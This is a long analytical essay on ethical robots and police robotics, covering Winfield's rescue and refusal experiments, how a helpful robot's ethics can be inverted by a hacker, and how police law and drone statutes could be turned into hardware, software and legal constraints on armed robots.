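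Winfield considers this robot an explicit ethical agent because it models the consequences of its actions and applies an ethical rule to them. But in his Robohub article, he also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it has to follow the harm-minimising rule in its code and cannot justify its choices afterwards.

### Robots that refuse orders

Nobody gave the 2014 rescuer any orders. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, tested what happens when an order conflicts with someone's safety. They used two Naos, humanoid robots about 60 cm tall, and borrowed Arkin's idea of a separate layer of software that vets a robot's actions. The Nao playing the human could tell the other, in speech, to go to one of two tables, and the experimenters had designated one table as dangerous. The robot predicted where each of them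 would end up and scored their safety from 0 to 1:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the dangerous table. If the human's predicted safety was above 0.75, which corresponds to a distance of more than about 36 cm, the robot took account of its orders and its own safety. At or below 0.75, it considered only the human's safety.

Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments and plotted five trials of each. The robot avoided the dangerous table when it had no orders, and went there when the human ordered it to. When the human walked towards danger, the robot intercepted the human. In the last experiment, the human ordered the robot to the safe table and then set off for the dangerous one. The robot disobeyed, stopped the human, and then carried out the order. To prevent needless switching, the software imposed an action only if it scored at least 0.2 more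 than the next best. If two people had been in equal danger, the two rescues might have scored too closely for the software to impose either, but this study had only one human to save.

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, programmed a Nao to refuse aloud and give a reason. They list five questions for a robot to settle before it accepts an order. Does it know how to do the task? Is it physically able to? Can it do it now, given its other goals? Does its social role oblige it to? Would the task violate a norm? The last two questions enter a logical rule:

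obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

A robot adopts an action as a goal if it is obliged to do it and nothing permits it not to. The demonstration used a single norm, which permits a robot to refuse anything that might harm someone, including itself. When a person told the Nao robot to walk off an edge, it refused because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the instruction, it objected that this was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked.

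This was a demonstration, without a count of trials, and the robot could not check the promise. A police robot like this might refuse to advance on a man until an officer assured it that the man was armed. If the person giving the order can remove the robot's objection with a claim it cannot check, the refusal offers little more protection than a use rule.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes limits on who can overrule a robot. A user could override a refusal if the order endangers only the user, or if it is unethical or illegal, provided the user understands the violation and accepts liability for it. Nobody could override a refusal that protects bystanders. This is awkward in policing, where the user is the officer, because an officer could not make the robot drive into a suspect but could make it carry out an unlawful search by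 accepting liability, and the person whose home it searched would have no say.

How a robot words its refusal also matters to people. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) showed 97 Americans videos of someone telling a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. Each participant watched three of these orders and chose the best of four refusals to each. Of the 291 choices, 132 were for a refusal that gave only the moral reason, and 126 were for one that also gave the robot's chance of failing. Only 13 were for a refusal that gave the chance of failing alone, and 20 were for one that gave no reason. The stated chance of failing was 10% for pushing, 50% for dropping and 100% for throwing. The researchers scripted every refusal, so the Nao did not have to recognise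 that the order was wrong. A robot with a design constraint could give the moral reason just as well if its designers recorded a sentence explaining each constraint.

### What a toy arena can establish

People still cite the rescue experiments as evidence that ethical robots work. The experiments show that a robot can choose well when its predictions are right, but the researchers deliberately made prediction easy. The human stand-ins moved in straight lines and reliably turned or stopped when the robot came close. In the 2017 study, the stand-in's top speed was about 3 cm a second. A police robot in the street would have to find the hazard with its own sensors and predict where a frightened person might run, and that person might not turn or stop when the robot drove into their path.

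We learn more from the failures than from the successes. The rescuer robot dithered even though it had nearly perfect information, so better sensors alone would not have solved the problem.

A home is a little more like the arena, since an installer can map the rooms and the robot can learn about the resident. But the robots in these experiments measured harm by distance from a dangerous spot. That works for a hot stove or the top of the stairs, but not for the humiliation of a woman whose robot follows her into the bathroom.

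In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied mathematical verification to the rescue robot's choices. To do this, they replaced the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). Such a proof can show that the robot chooses correctly given its predictions, but researchers still have to find out how often those predictions are wrong.

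### Turning a helpful robot against its user

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield used similar equipment to show how easily someone could corrupt such a robot. They based the experiments on the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and the player has to guess which. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. The Nao playing the human set off towards one of them. The experimenters had told the assistant robot, but not this Nao, which button was correct.

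About once a second, the assistant compared five actions: doing nothing, going to the left or right button, and pointing at the left or right button. It assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed. For each action it predicted where both of them would end up, and scored the human's outcome (q_h) and its own (q_e) with the same formula as in the 2017 study, except that d was now the distance from the incorrect button. Standing on that button scored about 0.08, and standing a metre away scored almost 1. One line of code then determined the overall value, q, of the action:

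- Helpful robot: q = q_h
- Competitive robot: q = q_e
- Aggressive robot: q = −q_h

The robot carried out the action with the highest q, as long as the highest and lowest q values differed by more than 0.2. The helpful robot did nothing when the human was heading for the correct button. When the human was heading for the wrong one, the robot waved its arms and pointed to the other, and the human changed direction. The competitive robot always went to the correct button itself, blocking a human who was heading there and letting one who was heading for the wrong button carry on. The aggressive robot pointed to the wrong button when the human was heading for the correct one, and did nothing when the human was already heading for the wrong one.

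The robot's scoring explains this last result. If the human is heading for the wrong button, doing nothing scores about 0.08 and pointing to the correct one scores about 1, so the helpful robot points. Adding a minus sign changes the scores to −0.08 and −1, so the robot does nothing. It still predicts outcomes as accurately as before, but now uses those predictions to make the human lose.

In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, and concluded that engineering could not prevent misuse, which would take governance and legislation. By the final version (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), the same experiments had led them to "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into any safety-critical robot. They now worried that a dishonest manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits users, that a user or technician might choose bad ethical settings and, most seriously,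 that hackers might alter the ethics of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Winfield acknowledged the change of view in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018).

Vanderelst and Winfield would prevent bad settings by not making any settings adjustable. By contrast, *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a simulated elder-care robot whose character can be tuned to the ethical demands of its surroundings. To guard against hackers, Vanderelst and Winfield suggest encryption, or making the robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and run without them if the check fails. They doubt that either would stop a determined attacker.

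### Whether a constrained robot resists the same change

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that robots without explicit ethics are much harder to turn into weapons, because explicit ethics makes a robot's behaviour depend on a small number of rules. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't include a robot with built-in constraints for comparison.

A patrol robot might have only one rule about people, which is to stop when one comes within a metre. If a hacker deletes the rule, the robot becomes dangerous because it will hit people who happen to be in its way. But it still cannot predict where people are going or judge what is bad for them, so it cannot seek them out or deceive them. The attacker would have to write the software for those predictions and judgments, as the Nao's designers had already done.

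So a constrained robot is harder to turn against people if it lacks the means to predict and evaluate what happens to them. Many ordinary robots have some of those means. A delivery robot may plan its route by adding a penalty for passing close to pedestrians, and reversing the sign of that penalty would make it steer towards them, even though the robot does not reason about ethics. Driverless cars already have to predict pedestrians' movements, so adding ethical reasoning to them gives an attacker less new capability than adding it to a simpler machine would.

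A constraint in software can also be as easy to delete as an ethical rule. Limits in hardware don't have this weakness, but they prevent only the kinds of harm they cover. All three versions of the Nao had the same obstacle avoidance, which stopped them half a metre from each other, but the aggressive one still did harm by pointing. On a police robot, a ban on weapons would not stop corrupted software from sending officers to the wrong address.

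### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Tests of explicit ethical reasoning on physical robots are still rare and small. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a test on ARI, a humanoid robot that guided a user through physical exercises. Depending on the conditions, ARI either displayed the next exercise or asked whether the user wanted to rest, stop or continue. ARI responded correctly, but the researchers tested only one representative rule. That rule had the "if the facts are p, do x" form that Rosas associates with implicit ethical agents, so the test reveals little about moral judgement.

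Other recent work remains in simulation. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) describes software that settles conflicts between two people's requests to a TIAGo service robot. The researchers invented ten users with different ethical preferences, and the simulated robot went to the correct user's room in all 90 test cases. They had derived the correct answers from the same invented preferences, so the perfect score shows that the software applies preferences correctly but doesn't show whether real people would accept its decisions. For robot arms, *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) describes a "clear research gap" in real-time ethical control that combines learned perception with rules people can interpret.

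*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), also a simulation study, comes closest to directly comparing constraints with learned judgement. The researchers trained software agents to respond to orders of uncertain risk by complying, asking for clarification, proposing a safer alternative, or refusing in one of four styles. Some agents learned only from rewards and penalties, which covered safety, progress on the task and the trust of the person giving the orders. For others, the researchers used action masking, which removes "comply" from the agent's options when the risk is high. Masking eliminated unsafe compliance. A third method, which trained agents to stay within a budget of violations, made them overcautious and slower to complete the task.

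The masked agent still chose among the remaining options using what it had learned, much as Poulsen's wheelchair makes ethical decisions only within its safety limits. A physical robot would also have to use its own sensors to judge the risk.

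## Turning police law into constraints a robot can keep

Most prohibitions in police law have exceptions. Officers may not enter a home without a warrant unless someone inside is screaming for help, and they may not shoot anyone unless a life is in danger. A designer who turns such a rule into a constraint has to include the exception and give the robot a way to tell when it applies. For some rules, a clock or a database is enough. The rules on force are the hardest to build in because their exceptions depend on what another person is about to do.

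### When police may use force

The main international standard dates from 1990, when a United Nations congress in Havana adopted basic principles on the use of force and firearms. Under these principles, police should try non-violent means first. They may fire at people only in a few situations, chiefly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may kill intentionally only when there is no other way to protect life. *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (Asaro, 2016) derives four conditions for lawful force from these principles and an older UN code of conduct. The force must be necessary to prevent imminent death or grave injury, it must be directed only at the person who poses the threat, it must be proportionate to that threat, and police must answer to the public for it.

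Human Rights Watch (2025) applies similar conditions to autonomous weapons, which it expects both police and armies to use. It argues that these weapons could not interpret complex situations well enough to judge whether force was necessary or proportionate.

American courts instead ask whether force was objectively reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, judged from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), quoted in Police Magazine, the Supreme Court listed three factors to consider: how severe the crime is, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to anyone's safety, and whether he is resisting arrest or fleeing. Police may use deadly force to stop an unarmed suspect from escaping only if they have probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury, according to the Sandra Day O'Connor Institute's summary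 of *Tennessee v. Garner*. FLETC's *Part II*, a training text for US federal officers, quotes the Court's warning that reasonableness is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application".

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a narrower test that would have been easier to program. In 2016 an officer near Houston stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, the officer jumped onto the doorsill and two seconds later fired the first of two shots into the car. Barnes died. Applying the narrower test, the lower courts considered only those two seconds, in which the officer could reasonably have feared for his life, and ruled the shooting lawful.

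The Supreme Court sent the case back and held that courts must consider all the relevant circumstances, including the reason for the stop and what both men had done earlier. Earlier events can make the same movement look threatening or innocent. There is no "on/off switch" for lawful force and no limit on how far back a court may look. A robot could have applied the lower courts' rule to whatever its cameras were recording at that moment. To apply the Supreme Court's rule, it would have to know why the encounter began, follow everything the two men said and did, and use that context to interpret the car's movement.

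A manufacturer would also have to choose between these standards. Asaro points out that many American rules let police use force to make someone obey an order or to stop a fleeing person who poses no serious danger, and that the international standard permits neither. He thinks that an engineer who built the looser rules into a robot would be complicit in human rights violations, and that local rules are acceptable only where they are stricter than the international standard.

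### What an armed robot would have to recognise

Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, writes about what he calls the "deadly design problem". Designers of police robots must decide whether violent force should be among the robot's possible actions at all and, if so, how to keep it lawful. He accepts that a robot might learn to recognise raised hands. But his Robocop paper describes many other things that an armed robot would have to work out:

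- Is the object in the person's hand a gun or a toy? If it is a cane, a hammer or an oxygen tank, is the person using it as a weapon?
- Is a movement a threat, an involuntary reaction, or an attempt to obey, such as reaching into a pocket for identification?
- Does someone who makes a spoken threat have the means to carry it out?
- Is the harm imminent, and is anyone in danger apart from the person making the threat?
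- Can the person hear and follow instructions, or is he deaf, mentally ill, on drugs or having a seizure?
- Would talking, giving a warning or moving between the two people work instead?
- How severe is the threatened injury compared with the injury that force would cause?
- Has the person now given up?

People get these questions wrong too. Asaro mentions a deaf man whom police shot for not following spoken orders, and shootings over toy guns in playgrounds and in the toy section of a Wal-Mart. At the trial over the beating of Rodney King by Los Angeles police, experts went through the video frame by frame and interpreted an ankle movement while he lay face down as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. Anyone who trains a robot to recognise threats must choose whose interpretation of such movements to use. If the robot is trained on the judgments of police experts, the public may not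 know which movements it will classify as threatening.

Intentions are harder still. A model may estimate how often people who behave in a certain way go on to attack, but Asaro argues that this differs from knowing what a particular man is about to do. Acting on the estimate can also make it come true. If a robot advances on a frightened man because it predicts an attack, he may raise his knife in response.

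In 2016, Asaro thought some of these tasks were nearly impossible for any foreseeable robot. Software has since become much better at recognising objects and understanding speech, so the parts of his argument that depend on poor perception are weaker now. Human Rights Watch still maintains that autonomous weapons could not read subtle cues in people's behaviour or talk someone down.

Other parts of Asaro's argument do not depend on the technology. Proportionality requires someone to compare the value of different outcomes as well as their probability, and a person is legally expected to answer for that judgment. He also contrasts the use of force by robots with automated speeding fines. A driver caught by a speed camera while taking a woman in labour to hospital can explain later and have the fine cancelled, but someone killed by a robot cannot be helped by an appeal.

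A robot, however, has no life to protect, so it has no right of self-defence and can take risks an officer could not. Asaro counts this as an advantage because many police shootings begin with a threat to the officer. Hamilton and Shackelford (2025), in *Robocops to the Rescue?*, want robots to be part of police reform because they would reduce face-to-face encounters and might make policing more objective. Supporters of armed robots add that officers would be calmer at a distance, and that a robot could get close enough to an armed person to use a Taser instead of a gun.

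Most of these benefits come from keeping the officer out of danger, which an unarmed robot also does. Only the last one requires a weapon, and it must be weighed against the risk that officers will use force more readily on someone they see on a screen. Asaro asks researchers to stop designing robots that use violent force against people, and the Policing Project's *Force* proposes a similar moratorium for police agencies.

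### Why most weapon alarms on patrol would be false

The first item on the list, recognising a weapon, looks like the easiest to automate. Suppose that a patrol robot has 100,000 encounters with people in a year, and that a weapon is involved in 100 of them. Its detector catches 95% of weapons and wrongly flags 1% of unarmed people. These figures are invented, but they would look good in a brochure. Over the year, the detector would produce:

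- true alarms: 95% of 100 = 95
- false alarms: 1% of 99,900 = 999
- share of alarms that are false: 999 / (95 + 999) ≈ 91%

If the robot used force at every alarm, about ten of every eleven people it hurt would be unarmed. It would also miss five people with weapons. Most alarms would be false because there are 999 unarmed people for every armed one, so even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the weapons do. Even if the detector caught every weapon, about 91% of its alarms would still be false. To bring the share of false alarms down to 50%, the makers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. To bring the share down to 1%, they could allow only about one false alarm in the year.

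The mistakes would probably also be spread unevenly. A detector that misclassifies a man's oxygen cylinder as a weapon might do so every time he walks past.

A police department might reply that it would send an armed robot only to calls where someone had already reported a gun. If half the people at such calls were armed, the same detector would produce 475 true alarms and 5 false ones in 1,000 encounters, so only about 1% of its alarms would be false. The base-rate argument is therefore strong against armed robot patrols but much weaker against using a robot at a siege.

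But reports of guns can be wrong. In Chula Vista, California, a caller reported a man waving a gun, and the operator of a police drone saw that it was a lighter and told the officers who were on their way. Even a correct report establishes only that a person has a weapon. Where carrying guns openly is legal, that person may not be breaking the law or threatening anyone.

The rule "use force only against a threat" depends on a judgement about what counts as a threat. Testers could confirm that the robot never uses force unless its threat alarm has gone off, but they still wouldn't know how often the alarm was right. "Never use force" requires no such judgement. Designers must still define force, which for a 400-pound patrol robot should include driving into people and pinning them against a wall. But they can settle this in advance by fixing the robot's equipment, its top speed and how close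 it may come to anyone.

### Rules that limit the police and rules that give them powers

Force is only a small part of police law. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, in *Regulating Police Robots*, consider whether legislators could extend the existing rules for officers to robots. They distinguish rules that constrain the police, such as the warrant requirement or the ban on coercive interrogation, from rules that empower them, such as those that allow them to frisk a suspect. Many rules do both. For example, police may detain someone, but not for an unreasonable time.

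Constraining rules protect the public from harm, and an arbitrary search does as much harm when a robot carries it out. The reasons for empowering rules transfer less well. Society may want officers to patrol and make arrests without wanting robots to do so. Many powers also exist because officers face danger and have to decide in a split second, which is much less true of someone operating a robot from a distance. If a suspect fires at officers, they may be justified in shooting back, but firing at a robot hardly justifies force against him. Isaacs and colleagues call the mistake of treating robots just like officers the "human analogue trap". To avoid it, they ask three questions about each area of policing:

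1. Do we want robots to do this job at all?
2. Is there a reason to give a robot the same latitude as an officer?
3. Would a robot cause the harms that the existing rule is meant to prevent?

If the answer to the third question is yes, they see a strong case for applying the same rule to robots.

Designers can also use the distinction between powers and limits. They can leave out a power, because a robot doesn't break the law by being unable to frisk people, but they must include the limits. An exception to a limit is itself a power, so they can often leave it out or let a person invoke it.

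Robots do not yet make **stops**, in which police briefly detain someone. Isaacs and colleagues doubt that people would trust a robot to make stops fairly, and suggest that society might ban robotic stops or require an officer to supervise them. If robots did make stops, they should be held to the same limits as officers, who need reasonable suspicion of a crime and may not detain someone for unreasonably long. Neither limit is easy to program, because what counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. A timer could remind an officer to end the stop or justify continuing it, but it could not determine whether the delay was reasonable.

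A **frisk** is a pat-down of a suspect's outer clothing. Courts allow it to protect the officer, so there is little reason to let a robot do it. If officers beside the robot fear a hidden weapon, that reason applies again, but they can do the frisk themselves. A designer who removes this option has to consider the robot's sensors as well as its arms, because Isaacs and colleagues mention proposals for police robots with scanners that see under clothing. Such robots could search everyone on a street without touching them.

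Whether to use a robot for a **home search** may depend on the house. A robot at the door is a show of force, but it may be worth using where a suspect could have set traps. Police should still need a warrant, since a resident loses as much privacy to a robot's camera as to an officer. Their power to make a protective sweep, a quick check of the home after an arrest, should be narrower when they use a robot. Sweeps are allowed partly to protect officers and partly to protect others in the home, so Isaacs and colleagues suggest letting a robot make one only when police have reason to believe that someone else is there.

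Before questioning an arrested person, police must **read the suspect's rights**, including the rights to remain silent and to have a lawyer. The warning is meant to prevent coercion, which Isaacs and colleagues think a robot might make worse. Software can easily handle part of this rule by playing the warning in the suspect's language and blocking questions until it has finished. An officer still has to judge whether a drunk or terrified person has understood it.

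The table sorts some of these norms by how a designer could handle them.

| Treatment | Police norm | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the option | No force against people | Fits no weapon or mount; limits speed and contact |
| Remove the option | No frisking | Fits no scanner that sees under clothing; prevents the arm from touching people |
| Check a simple condition | Warrant before a home search | Keeps the robot out until there is a recorded warrant for that address and time |
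| Check a simple condition | Warning before questioning | Blocks questions until the warning has played |
| Check a simple condition | A record of every flight | Prevents take-off if the log is not running |
| Leave to a person | Reasonable suspicion for a stop | Requires a named officer to decide and give a reason |
| Leave to a person | An emergency that justifies entry without a warrant | Requires a named officer to decide and give a reason |
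| Leave to a person | Necessary and proportionate force | Gives the robot no part in applying it |

Software can easily check a warrant because a judge has already weighed the evidence, decided that it justifies a search, and signed a document that names a place. The robot only has to match its position and the time to that document. Reasonable suspicion often arises on the street without such a document, so the robot has nothing to match. Many norms become checkable when the law requires a person to decide first and record the decision, so legislators can move a norm from the third group to the second by requiring a record.

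Isaacs and colleagues caution that applying existing rules to robots would not be enough. Those rules already regulate officers too little, and they were not written for a machine that can follow people all day. Some laws may also have been tolerable only because police did not always enforce them. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that people may want robots to catch every delivery van in a bus lane but not every jaywalker.

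### Ohio's drone law as a test case

Ohio's House Bill 251, which took effect on October 6, 2026, regulates police drones with a flat ban, a record-keeping duty, and a warrant rule with nine exceptions.

The ban on lethal weapons is the simplest part to build in. *Section 4561.63* of the Ohio Revised Code (2026) bars police from using a drone armed with any lethal weapon. A manufacturer can comply by leaving out any means of carrying or releasing one. That design would be stricter than the law, which does not ban less-lethal force (force intended to subdue without killing, such as tear gas or pepper spray).

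Record-keeping fits the second group in the table. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.64* (2026) requires police to document the flight data for every surveillance flight and verify that the data are accurate and complete. The code's *Section 4561.60* (2026) defines flight data to cover the planned and actual flights, including the path, duration and mission objectives. Software can log the path and duration and flag any departure from the plan, but it cannot verify whether an officer who typed "traffic accident" as the objective was telling the truth.

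The warrant rule is harder to turn into a constraint. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.61* (2026) requires officers to have a warrant to fly a drone inside a house or other place, or to use it to look inside, if they would need one to enter in person. Without a warrant or an applicable exception, prosecutors cannot use the recordings in a criminal case. This restriction governs how recordings are used after the event, so it gives little protection to a family filmed through a bedroom window if nobody is ever charged.

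A design constraint could prevent the flight. The drone would stay out of buildings until an officer entered a warrant and the software confirmed it against the court's records. Even then, it could fly only inside a geofence, a boundary set by coordinates, around the address on the warrant. In a block of flats, the coordinates may not separate one home from the next, so an officer would still have to check the door. It is also hard to stop a drone from looking in from outside, because the software would have to recognise windows. Limiting the camera's zoom would reduce the intrusion without requiring the software to recognise anything.

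Police need a warrant to fly a drone indoors only if they would need one to enter in person. They might not need one if the resident has invited them in, but a drone cannot reliably detect that. The designer can avoid the question by requiring every indoor flight to have on record either a warrant or a named officer's explanation of why none is needed.

The exceptions are in the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.62* (2026). Several of them seem to have simple conditions, but the conditions turn out to be incomplete:

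- **Border patrol.** Police need no warrant within fifty miles of a national border. A drone can check its distance easily. But Ohio's border with Canada runs through Lake Erie, so the zone includes Cleveland. The exception applies only to flights meant to prevent illegal entry or smuggling, and position alone does not reveal a flight's purpose. A designer who programmed only the distance would switch off the warrant check for a whole city.
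- **Disasters.** An official declaration of emergency would be an ideal condition for software to check. However, the exception also covers flights before a disaster and flights to help officials decide whether to declare an emergency.
- **Traffic and crime scenes.** The drone could check for a matching incident in the dispatch system. This works well for a crash on a public road. It works less well for a crime scene, which may be someone's living room.
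- **Large events and research.** Police may assess threats before a large event, and may fly drones for research or training with a school or other partner. A calendar entry or a signed agreement could serve as the record, but someone has to decide whether the event is large enough and whether the research is genuine.
- **What the naked eye can see.** A drone may observe what is "otherwise visible to the naked eye" from navigable airspace. This comes closest to a physical limit, because a manufacturer could turn off thermal imaging and restrict the zoom to roughly what a person could see from the same position.
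- **Emergencies and suspicion.** Police may act without a warrant in exigent circumstances, such as when someone is about to destroy evidence, and may collect information from a public area where they reasonably suspect criminal activity. Officers often have to judge both on the spot, with no earlier record for the software to check.

In *H.B. 251 Bill Analysis*, written for Ohio's legislature, Marcy (2026) notes that the US Supreme Court has let police in crewed aircraft observe what is visible to the naked eye but has not decided a similar case about drones. Lower courts have disagreed about whether warrantless drone searches violate the Fourth Amendment. A designer who programmed one reading of the exceptions would be guessing how judges will rule.

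It would be safer not to program any of these exceptions as automatic permissions. The drone would keep its warrant check everywhere, and an officer who wanted to rely on an exception would choose it from a list, give a name and a reason, and unlock the drone for a short time. In an emergency this has to be quick, perhaps a single button with the reason dictated afterwards, or officers will look for ways around it. A supervisor or a defence lawyer could later find out who made the decision, though the software would not ensure that it was right. The department could also count how often each officer claims an emergency and see whether anyone does so routinely, for example on half of all flights.

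The constraint would also have to change with the law. According to Marcy's *Synopsis of Senate Committee Amendments* (2026), the exceptions that senators added in committee include evidence in danger of destruction and the collection of information from public areas. A manufacturer that had programmed the earlier version would have needed to update its drones.

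## Keeping weapons off police robots by hardware, contract and law

Ohio bans lethal weapons on drones but not on ground robots, and bomb squads already have ground robots that can carry such weapons. Texas police have used bomb-disposal robots against people at least twice, in Dallas in 2016 and in Lubbock in 2024. Neither department had to buy an armed robot to do this, so a good test of any proposed ban is whether it would cover both cases.

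### Dallas and Lubbock

In July 2016 a sniper killed five police officers in Dallas, injured nine others and barricaded himself in a building. Police killed him by sending in a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives and setting them off. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, describe this as the first time police killed a suspect with a robot. American police have not done it again, according to the Policing Project. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* reports that a grand jury found the decision justified.

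It is hard to find a design constraint that would have prevented the killing. A bomb-disposal robot has an arm that can grip an unfamiliar package and carry it away, and the same arm can carry a charge towards a person. Many of these robots also have a disrupter, a barrel that fires water or a projectile to break a bomb apart before it goes off, which could kill anyone in front of it. A designer could remove both, but then the bomb squad would have no use for the robot. Software might stop the robot from approaching people while it holds something. But technicians may have to deal with a device beside a wounded person, so they would want an override, and the commanders in Dallas could have used it too. Removing the arm would also rule out other nonlethal uses. In Los Angeles County, also in 2016, police used a robot's claw to take a gun from an armed suspect.

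In Lubbock, the Texas Anti-Gang unit went to a motel to detain Felix Delarosa, a parolee wanted for tampering with his electronic monitoring device. He fired at the officers, nearly hitting one, and a police sniper shot him, according to KFI AM 640's *Texas Man Shoots At Police Robot; Robot Dodges Bullet, Teargases Him* (2024). Knowing he was still armed, the officers sent in a bomb-disposal robot. Delarosa threw a sheet over it and shot at it. The operator shook off the sheet and released tear gas into the room. After several minutes Delarosa crawled out through the broken window, and the operator drove the robot on top of him to pin him to the ground, according to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*. A SWAT team then took him to an ambulance.

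Preventing this would have taken two constraints, one for the gas and one for the pinning. A robot with no gas dispenser, and no spare connector to operate one, could not have sprayed the room, although its arm might still have pushed a canister through the window. To limit contact, some factory vehicles have a bumper that cuts the motors when it touches anything, but a bomb robot with such a bumper would stop at the first door it had to push open. A thermal camera could limit the stop to objects as warm as a person. That might well have kept the robot from pinning a man crawling out of a window, but it would also have left officers to approach someone who had been shooting at them.

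The legal scholar Ryan Calo thinks the focus should be on human decisions rather than the technology. In *Focus on Human Decisions, Not Technological Ethics of Police Robots*, he writes that he was shocked by what the Dallas police did, but that the question is whether it was legitimate to kill the sniper instead of incapacitating him, since a robot could do either. News coverage of Lubbock suggests why his reminder is useful. Headlines credited the robot with dodging a bullet and, in The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas*, with outwitting a man, although an operator controlled it throughout. Moral reasoning in the robot probably would not have changed the outcome in Dallas either, since a robot that weighed the sniper's life against those of the officers around him might have reached the same decision as the commander.

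But a commander chooses among the options other people have provided. Whoever specified the robot's arm, dispenser and connectors also made a human decision, months or years earlier and not under fire. Calo takes this into account. He says robots differ from other tools because they give police new abilities, and he wants policies on which uses are acceptable.

### Mounts and locked interfaces

Hardware limits work better on robots that never handle explosives. A patrol robot needs no arm, and its maker can give it a smooth shell without mounting points or an external power supply. A camera drone needs to lift little more than its camera and battery, so its maker can build it too weak to carry much else.

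General-purpose robots such as Spot are harder to limit because customers buy them partly for the equipment they can attach. A maker could lock the interface so that the robot supplies power and data only to payloads with the maker's digital certificate. A home-made gun mount would then get no power or trigger signal from the robot. However, a weapon with its own battery and radio would still work, as would a bomb with its own detonator.

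A legged robot might also be able to detect a weapon by its weight. It has to estimate the load on its legs to keep its balance, so its software could stop it from walking with an undeclared payload. The Massachusetts bill discussed below would let the state's attorney general grant waivers for developing technology that detects or prevents unauthorised weaponisation. A load check would be of little use on a bomb robot, which has to pick up undeclared objects.

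A less obvious weakness of a locked interface is that the maker can unlock it. If the company later decides to sell a Taser attachment, it can issue a certificate and quickly allow existing robots to carry it. A robot without the connector would need new parts. Buyers should therefore ask who can unlock an interface and whether the city would find out.

### What the makers promise

Boston Dynamics and five other companies, including Agility Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree, signed an open letter in 2022 pledging not to weaponise their robots. Boston Dynamics also binds its customers through terms of sale that "prohibit any attempted weaponization of the robot", according to a spokesperson quoted in Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. The Seattle police have said their Spot can't carry weapons, which is true at least in the sense that the contract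 forbids it.

A contract of this kind is a use rule, and a rather weak one. The maker may learn of a breach only from the news, and its remedies, such as refusing repairs or suing a police department, come too late for the person the robot has injured. A commander facing a sniper is also unlikely to think about the terms of sale. The company doesn't rely on contract terms alone. It helped develop the first Massachusetts bill against armed robots in 2023, and its vice president for policy, Brendan Schulman, said then that makeshift weapons on general-purpose robots "threaten public trust", according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. The company's support for a law is no less useful for having a commercial motive, since a viral video of a robot with a flamethrower is bad for everyone who sells robots to hospitals.

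Other companies have been less firm. After a national backlash, Axon, which makes the Taser, paused its work on a Taser-armed drone, a pause it could end at any time. *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026), written for EFF in June 2026, cites a podcast interview with Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, which supplies entire fleets for drone-as-first-responder programmes. Bry said the company had been wrong to give people the impression that it would prevent the military from arming its drones. He said it is easy to "sit back in a Silicon Valley office" and ban a use that seems evil, and he now considers this "ultimately misguided".

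Guariglia takes this to mean that Skydio won't restrict what any customer does with its drones. That reading goes further than the interview, in which Bry was asked about the military. Still, Bry changed his mind without a change of ownership or a new law, and a police department that had relied on Skydio's earlier position would have had no say. Bry reasonably argues that nobody elected him to decide which weapons a government may use. EFF reaches much the same conclusion from the opposite side, objecting that whether police arm drones currently depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on legislation. If neither the company nor its critics want the company to decide, legislators have to decide whether police may arm drones.

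### City rules and state bills

A city can change its rules on armed robots quickly, as San Francisco did in 2022. A new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and obtain public approval for using it, so the department had to write a policy for its robots. The draft, which EFF (2022) published, allowed police to use robots at arrests, during searches under a warrant and in several other settings. It also allowed police to use deadly force by robot when a threat to life was imminent and outweighed any other option. EFF objected that police could bring armed robots to every arrest, even if they could rarely use the weapons. On November 29 the city's supervisors voted 8 to 3 to allow robots armed with explosives in extreme situations. After public protest, they reversed the decision before the end of the year and banned deadly force by robot. Oakland police dropped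 a similar proposal within a week.

The San Francisco ban covers only deadly force, so it would have ruled out the killing by robot in Dallas but not the use of tear gas in Lubbock. The board has already changed its mind once within weeks, and it could do so again after a massacre.

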